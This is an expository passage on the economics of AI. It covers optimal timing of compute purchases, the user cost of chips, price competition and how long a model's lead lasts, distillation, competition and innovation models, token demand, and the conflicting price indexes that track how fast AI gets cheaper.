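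AI could also make compute cheaper by improving the design and manufacture of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which automating all software research and just 5% of research elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50% through better software alone, about 65% through better chip technology alone and 80% through producing more chips. These probabilities are judgements, and they apply only once AI can do the research.

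### When it pays to wait

If compute will be cheaper next year, a company may benefit from postponing its research. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) calculated when a long computation would finish sooner if researchers waited for faster computers instead of starting immediately. The paper, written by astronomers, is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

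Suppose a job would take N years on the best computer a fixed budget can buy today, and the speed that budget buys doubles every T years. Someone who waits s years before buying the computer finishes after:

F = s + N × 2^(−s/T)

Waiting a little longer delays the start by that amount but shortens the computation. The best moment to buy comes when the two effects are equal, which is where the derivative of F is zero:

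1 = N × (ln 2 ÷ T) × 2^(−s/T)

Solving for s gives the best delay:

s = (T ÷ ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 ÷ T)

Waiting shortens the total time only if N, the job's length on today's computers, is greater than T ÷ ln 2, where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of two years, that threshold is 2.9 years, so a shorter job finishes soonest if it starts immediately. For a ten-year job, the best delay is 3.6 years. By then the same money buys a computer 3.5 times as fast, which does the work in 2.9 years, so the job is finished after about 6.5 years instead of ten.

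The calculation assumes that the company buys one computer and never replaces it. A company that rents can start immediately and keep moving the job to newer machines. If it spends the same amount every year, it finishes the ten-year job in 4.3 years, and delaying the start can save money but won't make it finish sooner.

AI training runs usually last months, so better hardware alone gives little reason to delay them. But algorithms improve faster than hardware. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the main stage of training falls to about a third each year. If hardware also doubles in speed every two years, a run that would take more than about eight months should start later.

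But better algorithms come from research, and if every developer waited for them, nobody would produce them. The same is partly true of chips, because chipmakers use revenue from current sales to pay for new designs. *Simulations* (2012), which makes a similar calculation for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

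### The cost of owning a chip for a year

Expected price falls also make chips expensive to own. The user cost of capital is what it costs to own a machine for a year, including the loss in its resale value:

User cost = P × (i + d − g)

P is the price of the machine, i the interest rate, d the yearly loss of value from wear and obsolescence, and g the expected yearly change in the price of an equivalent new machine. When prices are falling, g is negative and the user cost goes up.

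Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, estimated these losses from the prices of used Compaq and Gateway computers sold between 1990 and 2001. The price of an equivalent new computer fell by 32% a year. Obsolescence took another 8% a year and ageing 3%. At an interest rate of 10%, owning a $1,000 computer therefore cost about $530 a year, compared with $210 if new computers had kept their price. (Buyers also lost about 21% of the price as soon as they took the computer home.)

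The next table applies the same reasoning to a $30,000 chip, with interest at 10% and wear and obsolescence also at 10%. It calculates the cost directly, as the purchase price plus interest minus the resale value, because the formula slightly overstates the cost when prices change this quickly.

| Expected yearly fall in chip prices | Cost of a year's use, buying now | Cost of a year's use, buying next year |
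|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 10% | $8,700 | $7,830 |
| 30% | $14,100 | $9,870 |
| 50% | $19,500 | $9,750 |

A company that can earn $12,000 a year from the chip should buy it now if it expects prices to fall by 10%, but wait a year if it expects them to fall by 30%. The faster prices are likely to fall, the more useful a chip must be to justify buying it today, even though the same fall will make research cheaper later.

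Renters also bear this cost, because owners have to recover it from them. Statistical agencies therefore often use rents to measure user cost, as the encyclopedia entry *User Cost* explains. A shortage that keeps up the value of old chips makes them cheaper to own than buyers expected.

### Why companies may not wait

A company with rivals has to consider more than the price of chips. Suppose it wants to buy a million of the chips in the table for $30 billion and expects prices to fall by 30% a year. Using the chips for the first year would cost $14.1 billion. If they would earn only $8 billion that year, waiting a year would save the company $6.1 billion.

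But suppose five companies are competing for future profits with an expected value of $900 billion, as in the earlier illustration. If waiting reduces a company's expected share from 20% to 19%, it loses $9 billion, more than it saves. All five would save money if they all agreed to wait, but each would have a reason to break the agreement. Their customers might also object to the delay, since they would get better AI a year later.

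The size of this effect depends on how long a lead lasts. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help build better ones. The research loop shows when this would be true. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of chips, one is a year behind the other, and neither can copy the other's work. After 12 months, the leader completes its first doubling, and its algorithms are twice as efficient as its rival's. After 36 months, they are only a third more efficient if total research must quadruple for each doubling of efficiency, as in the first row of the earlier table, but almost 12 times as efficient if progress accelerates, as in the last row.

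If the loop fades, a company gives up less by waiting and can catch up with cheaper chips, but if the loop accelerates, it could lose the whole market by waiting. Companies don't know which case they are in, and a small chance of acceleration may be enough to make them rush.

A brief lead can also be worth having, for instance if it brings prestige or wins customers who are slow to switch. *Simulations* observes that scientists run enormous computations to set records that others soon break, even though these computations usually have limited scientific value.

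### Deflation in one industry

The same temptation to wait is one reason economists fear general deflation. When people postpone purchases, other people's incomes fall, which pushes prices down further. Central banks normally respond by cutting interest rates, but they cannot go far below zero. When prices fall by 3% a year, even an interest-free loan costs the borrower 3% a year in purchasing power.

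In 1933 the American economist Irving Fisher described how debt can make general deflation worse. A household that earns $50,000 a year and owes $100,000 has a debt of two years' income. If wages and prices fall by 10%, its income drops to $45,000 but it still owes $100,000, or 2.2 years' income. Indebted households and firms spend less and sell what they own to repay their loans. These sales push prices down further, which makes the remaining debts even harder to repay.

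Kurzweil answered the worry about deflation by distinguishing two causes. Prices fell in the Great Depression because confidence and the money supply collapsed, whereas computing prices fall because productivity rises, which makes people richer. This is a good answer to the fear of postponed spending, because money that customers don't spend on computers can go to other businesses. People also kept buying personal computers while prices fell by 32% a year, because having one now was worth more to them than the saving from waiting.

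It is a weaker answer to debt, which does not shrink when prices fall. Suppose a company borrows the full $30 billion for its million chips and repays a fifth of the loan in the first year. It still owes $24 billion, but if chip prices have fallen by 30%, the chips are worth $18.9 billion. The shortfall does little harm as long as the chips earn enough to cover the payments. If they don't, the lender may seize the chips and sell them, which lowers the value of every other borrower's chips. Fisher's spiral can therefore happen within one industry.

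Falling computing prices would have mixed effects on AI research. Developers that rent compute would pay less for it, perhaps far less than it cost to build, but those that own chips would take losses. Investors who had lost money on data centres would also be less willing to fund the next model. Kurzweil pointed out that the technology kept improving through the internet and telecommunications bust, even as more than $2 trillion of market value vanished. But chipmakers and internet firms already had paying customers, whereas AI developers still rely heavily on investors to fund their research.

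## Models of falling prices for what AI companies sell

An AI developer loses income when the price of its models' answers falls, even though cheaper chips reduce its costs. Economists studied the same problem in software, music and other information goods long before AI companies began selling tokens.

Companies with nearly identical programs keep undercutting one another even when the price no longer covers development costs, because they have already spent that money and still gain from any sale above the cost of a copy. A company that expects such a price war won't write the program.

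### How sellers avoid a price war

The economist Hal Varian argued in *Versioning Information Goods* (1997) that sellers should price information goods by their value to each customer, since costs are a poor guide. Shapiro and Varian, in *Information Rules*, turned the economics of information into practical advice for managers.

A company can bring in more money by selling several versions of a program. Suppose 100 professionals would pay $100 for a fast program and $30 for a slow one, while 1,000 casual users would pay $20 for either. With only the fast program, the company does best by charging everyone $20, which brings in $22,000. If it sells the slow program for $20 and the fast one for $90, it brings in $29,000. It cannot charge $100 for the fast program, because professionals would then get a better deal by buying the slow one.

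AI companies also sell different versions of their services, which The Decoder reports they increasingly distinguish by speed, specialisation and the amount of text a model can consider at once. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Five days later, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. The best models can therefore become more expensive while ordinary ones become much cheaper.

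Sellers can also bundle products. In an example from Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, one customer values a word processor at $120 and a spreadsheet at $100, and another values them the other way round. Selling the programs separately at $100 each brings in $400, while selling them as a $220 package brings in $440. Adding a program to a package costs the seller almost nothing, but an AI company pays for compute each time a subscriber uses its product, so it can lose money on its heaviest users.

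Customers may also stay because leaving is expensive. Varian cites a study in which installing a large business software system cost eleven times as much as the software itself. When customers are this unlikely to leave, sellers compete fiercely for new ones. Printer makers, for example, sell cheap printers to people who will later need expensive ink. Some of today's low token prices may likewise be an investment in winning customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that cheaper tokens make it easier for new companies to enter the market but also increase the payoff from features that tie customers to one provider, such as a memory of their past work.

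Each answer from an AI model uses compute, so competition pushes the price of an answer towards the cost of serving it, not towards zero. A company that charges only that much has nothing left to repay the cost of training. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the market was starting to price tokens like a commodity such as salt or wheat.

Still, sellers of the same model can charge very different prices. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied 43 open-weight models sold by both their developers and other companies. The developer typically charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest alternative. If the cheapest seller roughly breaks even, the developer keeps about 73% of its price after serving costs. The typical margin was 83% for Alibaba, 10% for DeepSeek and zero for Cohere. Some customers may be paying extra for speed,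 reliability or convenience.

### How long a lead must last

A developer whose model is better than its rivals' can charge more than the serving cost until they catch up. Whether it earns back the training cost depends on how long that takes.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1.5 billion a month after serving costs, until rivals match it and its earnings drop to zero. The developer recovers the training cost after 10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.7 months. The last column of the table assumes that cheaper compute halves the training cost.

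| Lead over rivals | Earnings | Result if training costs $10 billion | Result if training costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $6 billion | Loss of $4 billion | Profit of $1 billion |
| 6 months | $9 billion | Loss of $1 billion | Profit of $4 billion |
| 12 months | $18 billion | Profit of $8 billion | Profit of $13 billion |

Cheaper compute makes a shorter lead over rivals profitable, but it also helps rivals catch up. If halving the training cost shortens the lead from 12 months to four, the developer's profit falls from $8 billion to $1 billion.

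In practice, customers leave gradually. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most companies' models. After its launch period, the median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Its dollar revenue held up better because the market was growing.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that a frontier model's lifetime revenue equals about 0.4 years of revenue at its early rate if the market isn't growing. If the market grows 2.7- to 4.5-fold a year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues were growing, it equals 0.53 to 0.65 years. The model in the example starts out earning $18 billion a year, so its lifetime revenue would be $7.2 billion without market growth and $9.5 billion to $11.7 billion with it. At a training cost of $10 billion, the model would make a small profit at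 best.

These figures probably overstate how quickly large businesses switch models, because an OpenRouter customer can switch by changing a single setting. Developers reuse data, methods and infrastructure in their next model. When a developer pulled ahead of its rivals, its lead in capability shrank by about 40–50% a year, far more slowly than an individual model lost its share of revenue.

Among ten models with rough training cost estimates, the median model's lifetime earnings were 2.6 times the cost of its final training run. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final runs for that year's models. A model can therefore earn more than its final run cost and still not cover the cost of the research behind it.

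An open-weight release immediately ends the developer's lead over other sellers of the same model. It also shortens the leads of companies that keep their models secret. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap in capability between the best model and the best open-weight model shrank from about nine months of progress to four and a half, measured at the pace the frontier was advancing. If customers left as soon as an open-weight model caught up, this change would turn a $3.5 billion profit in the example into a loss of $3.25 billion.

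A rival can also shorten a company's lead through distillation, which means sending the leading model many requests and training its own model on the answers. This is cheaper than working out how to produce those answers itself. If distillation cuts a 12-month lead to six months, the $8 billion profit in the table becomes a $1 billion loss.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives reasons to think that distillation works less well than it seems. A distilled copy learns the original's answers without learning how it recovers from mistakes, which matters in long tasks. For example, a copy that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks. The original's intermediate reasoning would be the most useful training material, but its developer can hide it. Developers also slow down accounts that appear to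 be collecting answers automatically. Distillation is therefore a bigger threat to models that give short answers than to agents that work for hours.

A shorter lead discourages investment in the next frontier model, but open weights and distillation also give other researchers a better starting point. A university can study and adapt an open-weight model that it could not afford to train.

### Profit, rivalry and the incentive to improve

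In the 1940s, the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that temporary monopoly profits drive innovation because they reward companies for taking risks and fund further research. Perfect competition eliminates these profits, so on this view a collapse in AI prices would deprive research of funding.

However, a monopolist's existing profits can also make it complacent, because a new product partly replaces them. Economists call this the replacement effect. In Arrow's example from earlier, a monopolist makes units for $60 each, sells 20 of them at $80 and earns $400. If the new method cuts the cost to $40, the monopolist sells 30 units at $70 and earns $900. It gains $500, while an outside inventor would earn $800 in royalties.

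The threat of a newcomer can reverse this result. A newcomer with the $40 method could charge just under $60, take the whole market and earn about $800, leaving the monopolist with nothing. Inventing the method first is then worth the full $900 to the monopolist, more than to the newcomer.

AI developers face this threat constantly. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue, but it lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor. Across frontier models, however, Zhang and colleagues attributed about four-fifths of the lost share to newer models from rivals, and between a tenth and a third to the developer's own newer models, depending on the method. A company with no competition might delay a better model to protect sales of its current one, but an AI developer that did so would lose most of those sales to rivals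 anyway.

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) showed how competition could encourage innovation in some industries and discourage it in others. In their model, a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profits before and after it innovates. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a firm that is behind | $0 | $0 |
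| Profit of a firm level with its rival | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit of a firm that is ahead | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Gain from catching up | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Gain from pulling ahead | $6 billion | $8 billion |

Fierce competition lowers the profits of evenly matched firms, so they try harder to get ahead. But it also reduces what a lagging firm can gain by catching up.

When competition is mild, firms that fall behind have good reason to catch up, so many industries have evenly matched firms, which innovate more as competition increases. When competition is fierce, firms that fall behind tend to stay there, and more competition mainly discourages them. Innovation therefore rises with competition up to a peak and then falls, an inverted-U pattern that Aghion and colleagues found in data on British companies.

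The leading AI developers are fairly evenly matched, so a price war may give each of them more reason to try to get ahead. If one gained a large lead, low prices would discourage the others from trying to catch up.

The model assumes that firms can pay for any research that is worth doing. In the table, fierce competition raises the gain from pulling ahead to $8 billion but cuts current profit to $1 billion. A firm whose research costs $5 billion then needs outside investors. If they lose confidence, Schumpeter's concern still applies, even when the incentive to innovate is strong.

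### Competing through bigger budgets

The economist John Sutton studied industries in which companies attract customers by spending more on research or advertising. In these industries, a bigger market doesn't necessarily have room for more companies.

Suppose AI companies together earn $60 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $6 billion a year to develop a competitive model. The market can then support ten companies. If their combined earnings double and development costs stay the same, it can support 20. But the larger market may lead one company to spend $24 billion a year on a much better model. If the others must match that spending to keep their customers, the market can support only five. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, because companies choose how much to spend and cannot get the money back if they fail.

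In such a market, cheaper compute may not reduce research spending or make entry easier. If the price of chips halves, a company can train the same model for less, but so can its rivals. Each then has a reason to spend the savings on a better model.

How far budgets grow depends on how much customers will pay for quality. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each customer has a minimum standard, so a better model attracts customers whom earlier models did not satisfy. The benefit of further improvement usually diminishes. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that an advantage of about a year of frontier progress multiplies a model's share by around 20 in programming, but by less than two in trivia. Developers that sell to programmers therefore have much more reason to raise their budgets than those that sell models for trivia.

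OpenRouter's market looks somewhat like the ones Sutton described. Its traffic grew enormously, but only three developers each held more than 5% of paid revenue throughout the year to May 2026. However, better AI models often cost more to run as well as to develop. The higher running cost leaves room for cheap, less capable models, which makes it harder for a few companies with huge budgets to take over the whole market.

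Some of this spending only moves customers from one company to another. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the profit a better model takes from rivals is about three-quarters of the benefit customers receive without paying for it. On this estimate, companies invest too little in better models, despite the race. But the calculation holds rivals' plans fixed and leaves out any harm AI might do to third parties.

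### Selling once or selling by the token

A company that sells a durable product also competes with its own past sales. Suppose customers pay $100 for a program that never wears out. If a new version is worth $130 to them, the company can charge them only $30 for the upgrade, because they can keep using the old one. The company has to keep improving the program to keep earning money from them. In 2001, the business software company SAP increased its quarterly profit by 78% during a technology slump. In his survey, Varian attributes the increase to sales of updated software to SAP's 14,000 existing customers.

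Buyers of durable goods may also wait for a lower price. After selling to everyone who will pay $100, the company is tempted to offer the program to everyone else for $50, and customers who expect this will wait. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that such waiting could force even a monopolist to cut its price close to its costs.

AI developers mostly rent out their models. A customer who used a million tokens yesterday has to buy more today, so an old model would keep earning money if nobody offered a better one. An AI monopolist would therefore have less reason to improve its product than a monopolist that sold software outright. Today's developers have to improve their models because they have rivals. Zhang and colleagues' economic model implies that a leading developer that stopped releasing new models would lose market share at a rate of about 87% a year.

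Open-weight models are more like software sold outright. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it, so its developer must offer something better to earn money from those users. Chipmakers face the same problem, because their customers can still use the chips they bought last year to answer requests.

### When cheaper tokens change the product

Lower prices may also lead customers to redesign their own products around AI. Zhang and Zhang (2026), who also worked on the later OpenRouter study, argued in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* that cheaper tokens lead software companies to build systems that use far more of them. They called this a structural Jevons paradox. *The Economics of Judgment* (2026), from the software developer's newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, explains that a tool that answers a question in one go becomes a system with several steps, more memory and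 more tools. In Zhang and Zhang's model, demand is "super-elastic", meaning price elasticity is above one.

The OpenRouter study sets out equations for this choice. Let d be the complexity of a company's AI system, such as the number of reasoning steps and tools it uses:

Efficiency of the system = 1 + φ × d^ν, where ν is between 0 and 1

Tokens per unit of output = 1 + ξ × d

The constants φ and ξ determine how much complexity helps and how many tokens it takes. Each additional step helps less than the one before but uses as many tokens, so the company adds steps until the next one isn't worth its cost.

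For example, suppose a company sells code reviews for $10 each, AI and labour are equally important in producing them, φ and ξ both equal 1, and ν is 0.5. The table shows the most profitable design before and after a 90% cut in the price of tokens.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Tokens per review | 2 million | 17.5 million |
| Token cost per review | $2.00 | $1.75 |
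| Reviews sold, relative to before | 1 | 2.6 |
| Total tokens, relative to before | 1 | 23 |
| Total spending on tokens, relative to before | 1 | 2.3 |

The price elasticity of demand is about 1.4, so demand is super-elastic. Total spending rises only because the company sells 2.6 times as many reviews; the redesign alone would have reduced spending by 12%.

This result holds only if the company sells all the extra reviews at $10 each. The best design depends on the price of tokens relative to the price of a review, so if competition from other companies using the same cheap tokens also cuts the price of a review by 90%, the best design doesn't change.

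The model also assumes that more complexity always improves the product and that the company can hire more workers at the same wage, about 2.7 times as many in the example. Adventures in Nodeland describes human judgement as the scarce resource in software. A shortage of people who can check the reviews would limit sales no matter how cheap tokens became.

Even super-elastic demand does not pay for AI research if competition has pushed the price of tokens down to the serving cost.

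To refute the theory, researchers would have to show that price cuts reduce total spending on tokens even after companies have had time to redesign their products. They would need to hold model quality fixed, since better models can take on longer tasks at any price. A good test would offer randomly chosen companies a lower price for the same model, then count the tasks they complete and the tokens they use per task over several months.

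The evidence is inconclusive. On OpenRouter, coding agents went from using 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, as the theory predicts, but models were also improving. When Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price on tokens per request, they got elasticities from −0.12 to +0.19, depending on the method. They could not tell whether a lower price increased or reduced token use per request, and assumed no effect in the rest of their analysis.

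Companies might also learn to use fewer tokens. *The Inference Economy* (Niankara, 2026) proposes that token use per software developer first rises and then falls as developers find more efficient ways of working. The paper tests its statistical methods on simulated data with this pattern built in, so it does not show that real developers behave this way. If they do, token use could eventually fall even while tokens keep getting cheaper.

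## Price indexes for computing and for AI

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% to 900-fold a year. Some studies track the price of a particular model, while others track the price of a given level of ability or a finished piece of work. The choice matters for the funding of AI research, because the quantity sold must grow 13-fold to maintain revenue after a 13-fold fall in price, but only slightly after a fall of 7%.

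### How an index deals with quality

A price index compares the price of a product at different dates. This is simple for salt, whose quality hardly changes. AI developers replace their models every few months, usually with better ones, so an AI price index has to separate changes in price from changes in quality.

A matched-model index tracks each product's price over time and averages the changes. A new product enters in its second month on sale, because until then it has no earlier price to compare with. If the product was already a much better deal than older ones when it went on sale, the index misses that improvement.

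A hedonic index estimates what quality is worth. For AI, a simple version fits this equation to the prices of all the models on sale:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β measures how much extra a more capable model costs at a given date. Changes in the month effect show how prices move when capability stays the same.

A cost-per-task index multiplies the price of a token by the number of tokens a task takes. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) also accounts for failures by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, which gives the expected cost of one correct answer. This measure suits tasks where wrong answers are easy to spot, because the customer can keep trying until one is right.

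The three methods can disagree even in a market with only two models.

| | Old model, first year | Old model, second year | New model, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $9 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.20 | $0.18 | $0.25 |

The matched-model index falls by 10%, because it follows only the old model. To calculate the hedonic index, suppose a model with an 80% success rate normally costs twice as much per token as one with a 50% success rate. The new model's price of $10 is then equivalent to $5 at the old quality. The geometric average of $9 and $5 is $6.71, so the hedonic index falls by 33%. But a customer who switches to the new model pays 25% more for each correct answer, because the new model uses twice as many tokens.

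### The long fall in the cost of computing

William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators receive little of the gains from innovation, also compiled a price series for computing that covers a century and a half. Official statistics typically relied on a computer's inputs, such as its components. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002) instead measured the price, in constant dollars, of what computers could do. Its prices fell markedly faster than the official ones.

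William Nordhaus estimates that computing performance per dollar improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, then by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Based on his figures, AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. For recent AI chips, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of around 30% a year.

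| Period | Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Century before the Second World War | about 2% | 30 years |
| 1940–2001 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| 1980s and 1990s | about 78% | 1.2 years |
| Recent AI chips | about 30% | 2.6 years |

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the evidence to newer types of chip and to cloud computing. It found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. Productivity growth in many countries had slowed about a decade earlier, so the slower decline in computing costs cannot have started that slowdown.

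When performance per dollar grows by 30% a year, the price of a calculation falls by 23%. The company in the earlier example spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and the rest on salaries, which rise 5% a year. With compute 23% cheaper, the same budget buys 17% more research (1.3^(2/3) ÷ 1.05^(1/3) = 1.17), whereas it would buy 25% more if compute got 30% cheaper.

Results also depend on how researchers define performance. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus estimated the improvement since manual calculation at 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion times, depending on the standard. Spread over a century, this 45-fold difference changes the yearly growth rate by only a few percentage points. Price series for AI cover just a few years, so a much smaller disagreement can change the estimated rate substantially.

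AI chips raise the same problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as processing speed. By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while processing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An index based on processing speed alone would miss much of the improvement.

### What a fixed level of AI performance costs

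*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of AI fell by 39–43% a quarter for games and 50–52% for mathematics. Its main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

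That is around 80-fold a year, far above the average. Costs fall fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a level of performance. Two years later, they fall by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium for it. Part of the early decline would then come from shrinking profit margins. In a comment on the article, a reader, Nils Lehr, added that investors also subsidise low prices by covering AI companies' losses.

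According to Roodman and Bye, AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. These ratios compare logarithmic rates, so a 13-fold yearly fall counts as about six times as fast as Nordhaus's 55% yearly improvement. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) notes that the computing data end in 2001 and the direct AI data begin in 2023. A technology's first few commercial years may not be comparable with six decades of computing data.

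Gundlach and colleagues combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Their main analysis included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For a given score, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, they fell 4.7-fold a year, but the data were too limited to rule out no decline.

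Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of better technology from that of thinner profit margins. Prices for these models should stay close to serving costs because any company can sell them. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers concluded that better algorithms alone reduced costs about threefold a year.

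The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. It is based on a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of chip performance, but the title of the Epoch AI article cited for this figure gives 30% as the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which is a smaller change. Using that figure would raise the contribution of algorithms to about 3.5-fold.

The choice of models affects the estimate more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, costs on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would produce. They think this is because many developers pursue goals the benchmark does not measure, such as speed. The threefold estimate therefore describes progress among the best-value models and may not apply to the whole market.

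### The prices of the models on sale

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) studied list prices per token in three tiers of models. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but showed no clear trend in the flagship tier.

However, the tiers depend partly on price. The flagship tier contains models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls below that can leave the tier instead of lowering its average. GPT-3 cost $60 in 2020, and by 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost $0.10. In that 600-fold decline, the price halved every six months, about twice as fast as in any tier. Much of the decline happened because good performance became available in cheaper tiers. The boundaries also seem inconsistent, since Du's fitted curve for the middle tier starts at $61, although the tier's upper limit is $5.

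Du also compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and found that they cost 31.5 times as much per token on average. The premium varied widely. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI had been charging $15 for o1. Du concluded that the premium came from market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently that expensive to provide.

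In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculated both a matched-model index and a hedonic index from the same data. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages, and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year, and the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year over the same period, so the entire quality-adjusted decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. This is less worrying for AI companies than a falling price per token, because they can keep charging the same prices as long as they keep improving their models.

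The decline was also uneven. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. In the first seven months of 2026, the hedonic index did not fall.

An earlier version of the paper estimated the decline at 52% a year (0.73 in logarithms). That version included August 2026, for which Zhu used live web pages instead of archived ones. The index fell sharply that month, although the median price change among models listed in both July and August was zero. Removing August accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates.

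List prices leave out discounts for large customers, and Zhu's main index gives a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a hedonic index fell about sevenfold in a year when models were weighted equally and about 22-fold when they were weighted by use.

### Why the estimates disagree

The next table expresses each study's main result as the factor by which prices fell in a year.

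| Study | Price it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score, best-value models | 5- to 12-fold |
| Du, cheapest tier | List price per token | 1.9-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | List price per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, matched-model | List price per token of the same model | 1.07-fold |

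The gap between Roodman and Zhu remains when both follow the cheapest model. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model more capable than the median model of January 2025, and its price fell only 1.6-fold a year. For models above the 75th percentile of capability, the price fell 2.3-fold a year. The results also depend on the standard of performance, the period and whether the study counts tokens or finished answers.

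Prices usually fall faster for higher levels of AI performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. An earlier Epoch AI study of token prices found declines from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

A small improvement in a cheap model can cause a large price fall if the model then reaches the chosen score. Suppose one model scores 81% at $10 per question and another scores 79% at $1. If the cheap model improves by one point, the cost of scoring 80% falls tenfold. The cost of scoring 75% doesn't change, because the cheap model could already do that. So researchers who choose scores that only the newest and most expensive models have reached will tend to find faster declines. Costs can also fall unevenly within one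 benchmark. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Contamination can also exaggerate the decline in price. If a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a score of 75% used to cost $20 per question, and the cheapest model that can reach it without having seen the questions now costs $5 per question. If a model that costs $1 per question reaches 75% only because it has seen them, the apparent decline is 20-fold instead of fourfold.

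Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six of the nine testable benchmarks behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with contamination but could have other causes. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but a given difference in capability then corresponded to a much smaller difference in price, so improvements in the models counted for less in the quality adjustment. In one version of the calculation, the yearly decline in quality-adjusted prices shrank from 59% to 32%. Across all six combinations of benchmarks and statistical methods, it ranged from 29% to 59%.

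Roodman also relies on public benchmarks, as do Gundlach and colleagues, but nobody has shown how much contamination affects their results. Even a perfect benchmark would leave out the cost of checking an AI's work and correcting its mistakes, which may fall much more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions.

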